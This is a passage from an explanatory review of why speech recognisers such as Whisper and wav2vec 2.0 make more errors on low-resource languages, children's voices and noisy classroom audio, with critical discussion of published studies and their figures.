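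This account is plausible, but overall WER can't confirm it, because a wrong word may have many causes. Counting errors sound by sound is a better test. In *Hard to Be Heard*, Akavarapu, Daniel and Jäger do this for Archi and Rutul, two languages of the Caucasus with complex sound systems. They had about 50 minutes of recordings for Archi and 80 for Rutul, and gave wav2vec 2.0 a list of output symbols that matched the sounds of each language.

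Even when the encoder separates the sounds, the decoder may output the wrong words. In a language with little training text, it assigns low probabilities to the correct words, so it can output a similar-sounding word from a language with more training text instead.

Whisper's decoder writes text in pieces called tokens, one at a time. A program builds the list of tokens by starting from single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merging pairs that often occur together. Common English words end up as single tokens, while words in a language with little training text stay split into several. Some scripts also start at a disadvantage because each character takes more bytes. The word "Telugu" takes six bytes in the Latin alphabet and 18 in Telugu script (తెలుగు), so in the worst case the decoder must choose 18 tokens correctly to write it.

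Small error rates compound over that many steps. If the decoder got each token right 98% of the time, it would write a two-token word correctly 96% of the time and an 18-token word only 70% of the time. To reduce this problem, Radford and colleagues rebuilt the token list for their multilingual models, because the original had been made for English text. They still list tokenisation as a possible reason for the high error rates in Telugu, Hebrew, Chinese and Korean. The number of bytes per character can't fully explain those rates, since Tamil characters take as many bytes as Telugu ones, but Tamil's WER was only 17.5%.

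Keren and colleagues avoided byte fragments by giving each character its own token. Their list has 9,812 symbols, collected from all the transcripts. With it, తెలుగు takes six tokens. They left out characters that occurred fewer than five times in the whole dataset, so a rare letter in a small language could still be missing.

A model can also use tokens that match sounds. The isiXhosa spelling "hl", one of the items in Chevtchenko and colleagues' reading test, stands for a single sound. A model that writes letters needs two symbols for it, while a model with a token for each phoneme needs one. *Linguistically Informed Tokenization Improves ASR for Underresourced Languages* (2026) found that phoneme tokens substantially reduced WER and CER compared with tokens based on ordinary spelling.

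Whisper's decoder predicts the language of a recording before it transcribes any words, and an error in that prediction can put the whole transcript in the wrong language or script. On the FLEURS test, it identified the language correctly for 64.5% of recordings. The test includes 20 languages for which Whisper had no training data, but Whisper still misidentified about one in five recordings in the other 82 languages.

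A user who knows which language is being spoken can set it by hand if the model has a code for it. The codes for Omnilingual's decoder models also specify the script, which helps with languages written in more than one script, such as Urdu. Keren and colleagues left the code out at random during training so that the models also work without it.

### Help from related languages

Whisper's training set had only 4.1 hours of transcribed Afrikaans (Jacobs, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives*), but it also had thousands of hours of related languages such as Dutch and German. Afrikaans developed from seventeenth-century Dutch and shares many of its words and sounds. On FLEURS, Whisper large-v2 got 36.7% of Afrikaans words wrong, against 6.7% in Dutch and 4.5% in German. That error rate is too high for most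 purposes, but remarkably low for a language with so little training data of its own.

isiXhosa had neither its own recordings nor a close relative in Whisper's data. FLEURS results for Shona, a more distant relative in the Bantu family, suggest what to expect in such a case: large-v2's WER was 121%. When Jacobs and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on isiXhosa they had to pick another language's code, and chose Swahili, also a Bantu language.

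Being closely related to a language with more training data doesn't always keep errors low, though. Luxembourgish is close to German, but its WER was 88.0%. Occitan is close to Catalan, but its WER was 75.3%, compared with 7.3% for Catalan. This may be because a decoder trained on little text in the smaller language falls back on the larger language's spelling. For example, a model that correctly recognises the Afrikaans word "skool" but spells it "school", as in Dutch, still makes an error. Fine-tuning should correct spelling errors like this more easily than it can teach a model new sounds.

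Adding related languages later may help less. Jacobs and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on 56 hours of adult isiXhosa and then on five minutes of child speech. When they replaced the 56 hours with 200 hours that also covered isiZulu, Siswati and isiNdebele, the closest relatives of isiXhosa, WER fell only from 73.9% to 72.6%. The related languages may have added little because the model already had 56 hours of isiXhosa. A language with no adult recordings could gain more from related languages.

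XLSR-53 was pretrained on telephone calls in Zulu, a relative of the language being tested, yet Jacobs and colleagues found it consistently worse than Whisper, even with an added language model. XLSR-53 is smaller than the Whisper model they compared it with, and only a tiny fraction of its training audio was in Zulu.

### Word structure, tone, spelling and dialect

A language's WER depends on how it builds its words as well as on how many hours of audio a model learned from. Like other agglutinative languages such as Turkish, isiXhosa joins many parts into long words, so small errors raise its WER more. It also has far more distinct words than English, so an hour of speech contains fewer examples of each. After fine-tuning on five minutes of preschoolers' speech in each language, Jacobs and colleagues' model had a WER of 47% for Afrikaans and 80% for isiXhosa. The CERs were 28% and 34%,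 a gap of 6 points rather than 33, so much of the difference in WER comes from counting errors by the word.

Tone, the use of pitch to distinguish words, creates a different problem. In Yoruba, "ọkọ" is a husband, "ọkọ́" is a hoe and "ọkọ̀" is a vehicle, but writers often leave out the tone marks. If the training transcripts omit them, the model isn't trained to distinguish words by pitch. If only some transcripts omit them, it is trained to write the same sound in different ways. Radford and colleagues' program for tidying text before scoring also breaks up Bengali words at combining marks, and it can do the same to Yoruba words.

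Some languages lack even an agreed spelling. In *How human input can help NLP research meet real-world needs in emergencies* (2026), Kemp, Castillejo and colleagues at CLEAR Global discuss Rohingya, which has between 1.8 and 2.8 million speakers. Rohingya has several scripts and no standard spelling, so more recordings alone won't produce a useful recogniser. Somebody first has to choose a script and a variety of the language, and Kemp and colleagues argue that its speakers should take part in that choice. They also ask whether a system works as well for women as for men, which an average error rate doesn't show.

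Unsettled spelling also makes WER harder to interpret. Suppose one word in five has two acceptable spellings, and the recogniser's output and the reference transcript each use one at random. They will differ on half of those words, so the WER will be 10% even if the recogniser identifies every word correctly. Counting both spellings as correct would fix this, but requires someone who knows which variants speakers accept. Keren and colleagues found that inconsistent spelling was one of the two most frequent faults in the transcripts they commissioned.

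Taiwanese Hakka combines several of these difficulties. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Dialect-Aware Modeling and Conditioning for Low-Resource Taiwanese Hakka Speech Processing* that it is an endangered language with large differences between dialects and two separate writing systems. A few dozen hours of Hakka speech may therefore include only a few hours of any one dialect transcribed in any one script.

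Speech recognisers also struggle with dialects of much larger languages. *Are ASR foundation models generalized enough to capture features of regional dialects* (2025) introduced a 78-hour collection of regional Bengali speech and found that large pretrained models did badly on it, with or without fine-tuning. Training a model for a specific dialect reduced the problem. The total amount of Bengali in a model's training data can therefore overstate how much the model has learned about the speech of a particular district.

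Many people also mix languages within a sentence. A Kenyan pupil might say "Nimefika shuleni but teacher hayupo" ("I've arrived at school but the teacher isn't there"), which is Swahili apart from "but" and "teacher". A recogniser that chooses one language for the whole recording is badly suited to this. Umar, Bashir and colleagues (2026) write in *Thesis Proposal* that existing multilingual systems perform poorly at the points where African speakers switch languages, and that the usual scores hide these errors. If English words made up a tenth of a Swahili conversation and the recogniser got half of them wrong, those errors would add only five percentage points to the overall WER.

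## Why are children's voices hard for a model trained on adults?

Children have shorter vocal tracts and higher voices than adults, so the same vowel has a different pattern of frequencies. Their speech also varies more from one attempt to the next, and they pronounce some sounds in immature ways and often stop and restart. Engineers have long been able to correct for vocal tract length, and large pretrained models seem to learn much of that correction from their training data, but the other differences are harder to remove.

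### Resonance and pitch

Speech starts at the vocal folds, which open and close many times a second and produce a buzz. The throat and mouth resonate at certain frequencies and strengthen those parts of the buzz most. These resonances are called formants, and their pattern distinguishes one vowel from another.

The simplest model of the vocal tract is a straight tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. Sound resonates in such a tube when the tube's length is one quarter, three quarters or five quarters of the wavelength, and so on. Formant n therefore lies at

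$$F_n = \frac{(2n-1)\,c}{4L}$$

where c is the speed of sound in warm, moist air, about 350 metres per second, and L is the length of the tube. A shorter tube has higher formants:

| | Man, 17.5 cm | Woman, 15 cm | Young child, 12.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formant | 500 Hz | 583 Hz | 700 Hz |
| Second formant | 1,500 Hz | 1,750 Hz | 2,100 Hz |
| Third formant | 2,500 Hz | 2,917 Hz | 3,500 Hz |

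These are the formants of a neutral vowel, like the first sound in "about", and the child's are 1.4 times as high as the man's. A man with a first formant at 700 Hz is usually saying an open vowel, like the one in "hat", but his second formant is then at about 1,700 Hz. The child's neutral vowel therefore doesn't match any of the man's vowels. A model trained on men and women has learned to handle some variation in formants, but the child's are outside the range it learned.

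Telephone recordings make this worse because a traditional telephone line removes sound above about 3,400 Hz, which cuts off the child's third formant but keeps the adults'.

A child's throat is shorter relative to the mouth than an adult's, so the formants aren't all higher by the same factor. *Improving End-to-End Models for Children's Speech Recognition* (Patel and Scharenborg, 2024) makes the general point that a child's vocal tract is not just a smaller copy of an adult's.

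High pitch causes a separate problem. The buzz from the vocal folds has energy only at whole multiples of the pitch, called harmonics, and a formant can strengthen only those harmonics. A man speaking at 120 Hz has harmonics 120 Hz apart, so one is always within 60 Hz of any formant. The nearest harmonic can be 150 Hz away when a child speaks at 300 Hz.

Suppose the child holds a vowel with a first formant at 700 Hz and lets the pitch rise:

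| Pitch | Harmonics around the formant | Nearest to 700 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Hz | 600 and 900 Hz | 600 Hz |
| 350 Hz | 700 Hz | 700 Hz |
| 400 Hz | 400 and 800 Hz | 800 Hz |

The peak in the recording shifts by 200 Hz although the child's mouth hasn't moved. Whisper's frequency bands are only about 40 Hz apart in this region, so the harmonics appear in its input as separate stripes. The model has to infer the formant's position from a few of these stripes.

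### Variation between and within children

Children do not all differ from adults by the same factor, so one correction is not enough for all of them. *Acoustics of children's speech* (Lee, Potamianos and Narayanan, 1999), the source of the standard measurements, compared 436 children aged 5 to 17 with 56 adults. Younger children had longer speech sounds, higher pitch and higher formants, and each child varied more from one utterance to the next.

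These differences disappear at different ages. Speech sounds shorten quickly from age nine and reach adult length at about twelve. Variation in a child's pitch and formants may take another two or three years to reach the adult range. Boys' and girls' voices begin to diverge at about eleven and are fully distinct by about fifteen. Fourteen-year-olds vary less than adults on several measures, so if a recogniser does badly on teenagers, the cause is probably not acoustic.

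An earlier report by Lee, Potamianos and Narayanan (1997) attributes the trends to the growth of the vocal tract and better control over the muscles that move it. Poor muscle control is harder to correct for because its effects change from one attempt to the next. Suppose two vowels have average first formants 200 Hz apart. If a speaker's attempts at each vowel stay within 60 Hz of its average, the vowels never overlap, but if they vary by up to 150 Hz, some attempts at one vowel can have the same first formant as attempts at the other. Scaling every frequency by the same factor moves both vowels but doesn't remove the overlap.

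The 1999 study recorded nobody younger than five, so it doesn't cover the three- and four-year-olds for whom recognisers have the highest error rates.

### Immature pronunciation and hesitation

Many young children say "tup" for "cup" because they make the "k" sound with the front of the tongue instead of the back, which turns it into a "t". Others say "poon" for "spoon" or "fum" for "thumb". *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (Barbaro, Gena and colleagues, 2026) lists substituted and skipped sounds among the main obstacles to recognising children's speech, along with "s" and "z" sounds made with the tongue between the teeth.

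Speights and Pathak, in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, give the example of a child who says "My chest hurts" and a computer that outputs "My test works". A child who simplifies "ch" to "t" would pronounce "chest" much like "test", so the recogniser could identify every sound correctly and still output the wrong word.

When a child says "tup" for "cup", what a recogniser writes depends on its design. A CTC model without a language model may write "tup". Whisper's decoder may write "cup" if the child has just said "I'm drinking from my", but with no context it could as easily write "top" or "up".

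The right output also depends on what the recogniser is for. A child who sees "cup" and says "tup" has read the word correctly, so a reading test should accept it, but a speech therapist needs to see the "t". Barbaro and colleagues built their model, Broca, for therapists and trained it to keep such mispronunciations in its transcripts.

Sometimes the recording of a word doesn't contain enough information to score it. If a child sees "cap" and says "tap", the child may have misread the first letter or may say "t" for every "k" sound. A teacher who knows the child can tell the difference, but a program could do so only by comparing several of the child's words.

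Hesitations also raise the error rate. Barbaro and colleagues mention pauses, self-corrections, incomplete sentences and unconventional grammar. Suppose a child reads "the dog ran" as "the d- the dog ran" and the recogniser outputs "the duh the dog ran". If the reference transcript leaves out the false start, the two extra words give a WER of 67%, although the output is close to what the child said. A decoder can also wrongly correct a child's grammar, turning "he goed home" into "he goes home", because its training data contained few sentences with "goed".

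### Correcting for a shorter vocal tract

Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) tries to undo the shift in formants before the recogniser processes the speech. As Patel and Scharenborg describe it, the method has three steps:

1. A small model learns the typical frequency pattern of a reference speaker from recordings, which don't need transcripts.
2. For each new recording, a program tries a range of warping factors, written α and usually between 0.8 and 1.2, and keeps the one that brings the recording closest to the reference.
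3. The program moves each frequency filter from f to f/α over most of the range.

With α = 0.8, the filter for 500 Hz moves to 625 Hz. The energy in a child's voice at 625 Hz then appears where an adult's energy at 500 Hz appeared in training.

Matching the child in the tube example to the man would require α = 12.5/17.5 = 0.71, which is outside the usual range. With α = 0.8, the child's formants are at 560, 1,680 and 2,800 Hz, still 12% above the man's. In practice the mismatch is smaller, because the reference is usually an average over men and women.

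Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) and similar methods helped older recognisers a great deal. Potamianos and Narayanan's *Robust recognition of children's speech* found that models trained on adults had word error rates (WERs) two to five times as high for children as for adults. According to Patel and Scharenborg, combining frequency warping with model adaptation in that study cut children's WER from 15.9% to 8.7%. However, the tasks were simple, mainly digits and short commands.

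Elenius and Blomberg (2005), in *Adaptation and normalization experiments in speech recognition*, tested digit recognition on children aged four to eight. Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) and adaptation greatly improved models trained on adults, but even on this simple task, models trained on children were still better.

Patel and Scharenborg tested VTLN on a modern recogniser. They trained a Dutch model on 433 hours of adult speech and tried two kinds of improvement. One was to alter the training data, by changing its speed by 10% in each direction and hiding random patches of the signal. The other was VTLN, applied in both training and testing:

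| Dutch model | Children 6–13, reading | Teenagers 12–18, reading | Adults, broadcast news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult speech only | 42.9% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| With altered training data | 36.1% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| With altered training data and VTLN | 31.6% | 17.7% | 7.3% |

Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) lowered the word error rate (WER) by 4.5 points for children and 1.1 for teenagers, but not for adults. Among children reading aloud, the youngest gained most. We would expect this pattern if VTLN corrects for differences in vocal tract length. Even with VTLN, the WER was still 31.6% for children, compared with 7.3% for adults, though the comparison isn't exact because the adults were reading the news.

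Part of the remaining 24-point gap may still come from anatomy, because VTLN often estimates α badly. A VTLN model trained only on Dutch adults gave almost the same α to every group of children and teenagers. The table uses a version trained on about five hours of speech from adults and children, in three languages.

Results in the other two languages were mixed. VTLN reduced the WER for German children from 67.2% to 64.4% at best. In Mandarin, it reduced the CER for children in conversation from 38.8% to 37.1%, but it didn't help for children aged 7 to 11 reading aloud. Those children had a CER of 10.0% before VTLN, compared with 9.9% for adults reading. So at least when children of this age read aloud, their voices need not cause more errors, even in a model trained only on adults.

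Other methods change the recording itself by lowering a child's pitch, shifting the formants down or speeding up slow speech. The 2025 paper *Zero-Shot KWS for Children's Speech using Layer-Wise Features from SSL Models* tested all three changes on a system that searches British children's speech for keywords. Lowering the pitch to 0.8 of its original value and shifting the formants gave no significant improvement with conventional audio features, but speeding up the speech by a factor of 1.2 helped.

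Altering a child's recording to sound more like an adult's cannot recover energy that was never in the recording. If the child's harmonics fall on either side of a formant, software that lowers the pitch has to estimate what lies between them. Lowering the pitch also doesn't correct mispronunciations, such as "tup" for "cup".

### Do these corrections still help large models?

Changing children's recordings to sound more like adults helps speech recognisers much less when they have been trained on large datasets. *Effect of Speech Modification on Wav2Vec2 Models for Children Speech Recognition* (Sinha, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of wav2vec 2.0 on recordings changed in this way. Models trained on small datasets improved notably, while those trained on large datasets did about equally well with and without the changes. For children under ten, the changes helped even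 with large models, though error rates remained high. *Beyond Traditional Speech Modifications* (Sinha, Kathania and Kurimo, 2025) also found minimal gains for self-supervised models.

The same methods can be used in training, to give a model more varied examples. Fan, Shankar and Alwan (2024), in *Benchmarking Children's ASR with Supervised and Self-supervised Speech Foundation Models*, did this while fine-tuning Whisper's small model on MyST, the recordings of pupils talking to a virtual science tutor:

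| Change to the training speech | WER, development set | WER, test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Raised or lowered pitch | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Simulated longer or shorter vocal tract | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| Faster or slower speech | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| Randomly hidden patches | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Changing the pitch or the simulated vocal tract lowered WER by 0.3 to 0.5 points on the test set but raised it slightly on the development set. Hiding random patches worked about as well, although it has nothing to do with children's anatomy. The small gains therefore probably come from more varied training data in general. MyST pupils are in grades three to five, though, and younger children might benefit more.

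One explanation is that a large encoder learns to separate information about the speaker from information about the words. *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification* found that the first seven layers of wav2vec 2.0 are most useful for guessing a child's age and gender, while deeper layers hold more information about language.

Sinha, Kathania and colleagues (2025), in *Can Layer-wise SSL Features Improve Zero-Shot ASR Performance for Children's Speech?*, tested how well features from each layer of a pretrained model carry over from adults to children. They trained a small recogniser on 15.5 hours of speech from British adults and tested it on British children aged 4 to 13 reading aloud. They kept the recogniser's design fixed and varied its input. Conventional audio features gave a WER of 19.6%. Features from layer 6 of wav2vec 2.0 gave 7.8%,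 layer 15 gave 5.8% and layer 22 gave 5.2%. An older system that corrected formants had a WER of 8.7% on the same collection, so the pretrained features did better without any correction. The paper has no matching error rates for adults, so some of the improvement may come from better recognition of speech in general.

The paper's abstract instead highlights the gap between the 5.2% WER of the system using layer 22 and the 10.7% WER of wav2vec 2.0 when it transcribed the children directly. But the layer 22 system had a language model built from other transcripts in the children's collection, and the directly decoded model had none. The layer 22 system had also trained on British adults, whereas wav2vec 2.0 had trained on mostly American audiobooks. On American children, the WER fell only from 22.6% to 21.5%. A school should therefore not expect a 5.2% WER from an unadapted model.

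Changes to the input can still help large models. Whisper measures the strength of each frequency band in short, separate slices of audio. In *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization*, Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026) replaced this stage with one that follows how each band's strength rises and falls over time. The new stage smooths out changes faster than 25 times a second and learns how much to amplify quiet passages in each band. After the same fine-tuning on MyST, Whisper's small model had a WER of 11.1% with the new stage and 13.2% with the old one.

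The new filters have fixed centre frequencies spaced on the same kind of scale as Whisper's, so they don't improve recognition by moving children's formants towards adults'. Ahadzi and colleagues tested only children, so the new stage might help adults just as much. Their baseline also had a higher error rate than the 9.3% that Fan and colleagues got from the same model on a differently filtered version of MyST, and a stronger baseline might improve less.

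Adapting a model to each child also helps. In *Examining test-time adaptation for personalized child speech recognition*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025) updated recognisers during use, without transcripts, and accuracy improved significantly for both unadapted and fine-tuned models. So even models trained on children's speech don't fully adjust to differences between children.

### Comparing children with other children

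If the main difficulty were the difference between adults' and children's voices, comparing children with other children should solve it. Smit, Louw and Kamper (2025), in *Towards few-shot isolated word reading assessment*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They wanted to know whether a teacher could record a few examples of each word and have a computer check children's reading against them. The method needs no recogniser for the language, and it works as follows:

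1. An adult records 15 examples, or templates, of each of 16 Afrikaans words.
2. A pretrained encoder turns each template and each test recording into a sequence of frames.
3. A program stretches or compresses the sequences in time so that similar frames line up, then measures how far apart they are.
4. If the test recording is close enough to the templates for the target word, the program marks it as correct.

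The encoder, mHuBERT, had been trained on mostly adult speech, including some Afrikaans. The children were four- and five-year-olds from low-income communities in South Africa's Western Cape. The researchers cut single words out of stories the children had told rather than read, and used other words as simulated mistakes.

The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of two percentages:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

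TP is the number of correct words the program accepts and FN the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong words it rejects and FP the number it accepts. A program that accepts every word scores 50%, because it judges all the correct words accurately but misses all the wrong ones.

The researchers repeated the test with adults and with children's templates. These are the balanced accuracies on the development set for several ways of representing the audio:

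| Representation | Adults against adults | Children against children | Children against an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional audio features | 70.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| mHuBERT | 94.5% | 76.3% | 58.9% |
| HuBERT, reduced to a list of codes | 82.5% | 67.9% | 64.4% |
| Whisper's English transcripts | 85.8% | 61.8% | 61.3% |

With mHuBERT, accuracy was 18 points lower for children than for adults, even when the children's speech was compared with templates from children. It fell by another 17 points when the templates came from an adult. About half of the total drop therefore occurred without any mismatch between adult and child voices. This suggests that shifting children's voices towards adults', with VTLN or voice conversion, would solve only part of the problem.

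In practice, the program performed worse than the 58.9% score suggests. It accepted 92% of the correct words, which means it rejected only about 26% of the wrong ones, so a child could misread most of the list and still get a good mark.

Most of the trouble came from words that sound alike. For three of the words the researchers had added similar-sounding mistakes, such as "muis" (mouse) for "huis" (house). They report how well the program ranked correct words above wrong ones, on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is chance:

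| Word | Adults against adults | Children against children | Children against an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| sien (see) | 100% | 100% | 91.8% |
| water (water) | 100% | 93.5% | 82.9% |
| wors (sausage), with similar mistakes | 99.0% | 93.5% | 69.2% |
| nee (no), with similar mistakes | 100% | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| huis (house), with similar mistakes | 83.2% | 51.2% | 41.3% |

The program did little better than chance on children for "nee" and "huis", even with children's templates. Real reading mistakes often differ from the target word by one sound, so these two words are a better guide than "sien" or "water" to how the method would do in a reading test.

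Whisper's English transcripts of children's speech are unstable. For four child recordings of "hond" (dog), it wrote "and" twice, "honk" once and "I am going to go to the" once. For four adult recordings, it wrote "and" three times and "boom" once.

All the adult templates came from one man. The method still worked on other adults, both men and women, but a woman's voice is closer to a child's and might make a better template. The development and test sets each had only about four minutes of audio, with 6 to 15 correct examples per word, so differences of a few points mean little. For example, mHuBERT's balanced accuracy for children against adult templates was six points higher on the test set (65.3%) than on the development set, even though the researchers had chosen the cut-off to suit the development set.

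Recording conditions are a more serious problem for the comparison. Smit and colleagues note that background noise and microphone conditions varied more in the children's recordings. Some of the 18-point fall between adults and children may therefore come from the recordings rather than the children's voices. To separate the two, researchers would need to record adults and children in the same room, saying the same words into the same microphone.

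The researchers also struggled to find a single cut-off that worked for every word. As a best case, they tested a version of Whisper fine-tuned on five hours of Afrikaans child speech. Its balanced accuracy was 53.7% with one cut-off for all the words, barely above chance, but 89.9% with a separate cut-off for each word. So the fine-tuned model could tell correct attempts from incorrect ones for most words, but setting the separate cut-offs requires examples of children saying every word on the test, which few schools will have.

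### Weighing age, pronunciation and noise together

Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025), in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, tried to estimate how much each cause contributes. They ran wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, Whisper and MMS on about 42,500 recordings from a collection called CSLU Kids, in which 993 American pupils from kindergarten to grade ten read words and sentences aloud. They then estimated the effects of three kinds of factor:

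- physiological factors: age and gender;
- a cognitive factor: how well the child pronounced the words;
- external factors: background noise, the difficulty of the vocabulary and the number of words in the recording.

A program scored the children's pronunciation by comparing the probability of the sound the child was meant to say with the probability of the most likely sound at the same moment. If the two were equal, the pronunciation got the best score.

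Older children differ from younger ones in many ways at once, so a simple correlation between age and errors could mislead. The researchers therefore drew a diagram of which factors affect which others and used it to estimate the average causal effect of each one. For a cause X with two levels and an error Y, the definition is

$$ACE = P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) - P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0))$$

The "do" means setting X to a value, as in an experiment, instead of only observing it. These are the estimated effects on substituted words for the unadapted models. A negative number means that errors fall as the factor rises:

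| Factor | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | −9.20 | −7.96 | −5.10 | −12.54 |
| Age | −4.36 | −4.10 | −3.25 | −3.60 |
| Pronunciation score | −1.07 | −1.51 | −1.25 | −1.51 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | −1.08 | −0.99 | −1.21 | −2.19 |
| Gender | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The number of words had the largest effect in all four models, followed by age. Pronunciation and noise had smaller effects of similar size, except that noise mattered more for MMS. Gender made little difference.

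The numbers in the table rank the factors, but they aren't shares of the errors, so they don't show that age causes three or four times as many errors as poor pronunciation. They don't add up to a total, and each depends on how the researchers measured the factor. For example, the researchers sorted pronunciation into three levels, and a finer scale could give a different effect.

Some of the assumptions behind the ranking are also doubtful. The researchers didn't set any of the factors themselves, so the method works only if the diagram is right and includes every important common cause. It leaves out reading skill, although weak readers probably hesitate more and make more mistakes. It also treats age as physiological, but a ten-year-old differs from a five-year-old in reading, vocabulary and attention as well as vocal tract length.

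The diagram also treats age and the number of words as unrelated. In CSLU Kids they are closely linked, because pupils above grade five read different material, mostly single words. The WER of wav2vec 2.0 rises from 22% in grade five to 65% in grade six, which can't be an effect of growing up. If the method doesn't fully separate the two factors, it probably underestimates how much recognition improves with age.

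Pronunciation scores may partly measure a child's anatomy. The scoring program relies on a model of each sound's usual acoustic pattern, and if that model was trained mostly on adults, a small child's clearly spoken vowel can score badly. Noise can also lower the score, but the diagram has no arrow from noise to pronunciation. The written rules include a direct effect of difficult words on errors, but the equation that implements the rules omits it.

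Singh and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning on children's speech makes models less sensitive to age. The effect of age on substitutions fell from 4.36 to 2.12 for wav2vec 2.0, but only from 3.25 to 3.00 for Whisper. The paper's results also conflict on whether fine-tuning helped on the CSLU Kids recordings. In one set, the WER of wav2vec 2.0 falls from 54.0% to 32.4%, but in the breakdown by grade it rises in every grade, for example from 42.4% to 62.2% in grade one.

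## What does classroom audio do to recognition?

Classroom recordings contain other voices and echo, and the microphone is often far from the speaker. In a simulated classroom, background chatter raised one recogniser's WER from 8% to 33% on the same speech. Dutch researchers found a much larger gap between quiet and noisy recordings of children, with WERs of 5.5% and 70%, but the two sets also differ in many other ways, so noise can't explain all of it.

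### Noise, distance and echo

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the background. *Human Speech Perception in Noise* (2024) gives the usual formula, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{dB}} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 0 dB when the speech and the noise have equal power, and 20 dB when the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. It is negative when the noise is stronger than the speech.

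Suppose a child reads to a tablet 25 cm away. The child's voice reaches the microphone at 65 dB and the noise of the class at 50 dB. Each time the distance doubles, the voice loses about 6 dB, but the noise comes from all over the room and stays the same:

| Distance | Child's voice | Class noise | SNR | Speech power divided by noise power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 65 dB | 50 dB | 15 dB | 32 |
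| 50 cm | 59 dB | 50 dB | 9 dB | 8 |
| 1 m | 53 dB | 50 dB | 3 dB | 2 |
| 2 m | 47 dB | 50 dB | −3 dB | 0.5 |

In a real room the voice fades less than this, because the walls reflect some of it back. But the reflections arrive late, so the end of one speech sound overlaps the start of the next. A reflection that travels 7 metres further than the direct sound arrives 20 milliseconds later, which is one frame in wav2vec 2.0 or Whisper.

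Richey, Barrios and colleagues (2018), in *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus*, measured these effects by playing English audiobooks through a loudspeaker in furnished rooms. They recorded them with microphones at several distances and ran a recogniser on some of the recordings:

| Recording | Average SNR | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Original audiobook | 41.7 dB | 9.3% |
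| Played in a room, no added noise | 23.6 dB | 19.0% |
| With television | 22.2 dB | 27.6% |
| With music | 19.2 dB | 29.3% |
| With babble (several people talking at once) | 18.4 dB | 33.0% |

The room alone doubled the error rate. Television lowered the SNR by only 1.4 dB but added almost nine points to the WER, perhaps because much of its sound is speech. Babble caused the most errors, but it also had the lowest SNR. The recogniser dates from 2018 and was trained on only 500 hours of speech, so a current one would probably make fewer errors in all of these conditions.

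Children's recordings are often noisier than the data recognisers are trained on. *End-to-end acoustic modelling for phone recognition of young readers* (Gelin et al., 2021) reports an average SNR of about 20 dB for French children reading aloud, compared with 34 dB for Common Voice. Its model's PER was more than twice as high on recordings at 10 dB or below as on clean ones. *Self-Supervised Models for Phoneme Recognition* (2025), which also studies French children learning to read, reports a PER of 13.4% on the quietest recordings and 31.6% on the noisiest. Neither comparison isolates the effect of noise, because the children in the noisier recordings may also have been weaker readers.

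Cheap devices can make recognition worse. Their microphones may hiss, or distort when a child shouts, and automatic volume control can turn up the background noise whenever the child pauses.

### Why other children are harder to ignore than a fan

A fan sounds much the same from one second to the next, so software can learn its pattern from the pauses between words and filter it out. Background chatter, or babble, is harder to remove because it changes as quickly as the target child's speech and occupies the same frequencies. It is also speech, which the recogniser is trained to transcribe. If the child at the next desk says "dog", the recogniser may identify the word correctly but put it in the wrong child's transcript.

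Children's babble is especially difficult for a recogniser when the speaker is also a child. A pupil's voice is much closer than a teacher's to the other pupils' voices in pitch and formants, and in a reading lesson the pupils may all be saying the same words. Models have also had little training on children's babble. Attia (2026), in *Advancing Speech Recognition for Low-Resource Domains*, a University of Maryland dissertation on classroom speech, notes that there was no public collection of it to train on.

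Steady noise is a poor substitute for real noise in training. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) reports that Whisper and another model, fine-tuned to translate noisy English speech into Hindi, did worse in real environments when trained with steady random noise than when trained with noise recorded in such places. *Towards noise-robust speech inversion through multi-task learning with speech enhancement* (2026) found that, at an SNR of −5 dB, noise-reduction software restored speech less well from babble than from other noise.

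Two recordings of babble at the same SNR can affect recognition very differently. *Read My Lips* (2026) reports that Whisper's WER at −5 dB was 52.9% with cafeteria babble and above 90% with restaurant babble or a mixture of six talkers. This may be because a large crowd blurs into a steadier sound, while a few voices leave whole words audible. An SNR measured in a classroom is therefore only a rough guide to how well a recogniser will work there.

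To vary the noise while keeping the speech the same, Attia built a virtual classroom in a game engine. Twenty-five virtual pupils played recordings from MyST, the science-tutor collection, and a virtual microphone picked up the resulting chatter. Attia mixed this with clean speech from children and adults, and tested a wav2vec 2.0 model that had trained on both simulated and real classrooms:

| SNR | WER, noisy speech | WER after noise reduction | WER, noisy and cleaned speech mixed |
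|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 7.7% | – | – |
| 15 dB | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| 10 dB | 9.9% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| 5 dB | 12.7% | 12.4% | 10.6% |
| 0 dB | 17.2% | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| −5 dB | 33.0% | 29.6% | 22.4% |

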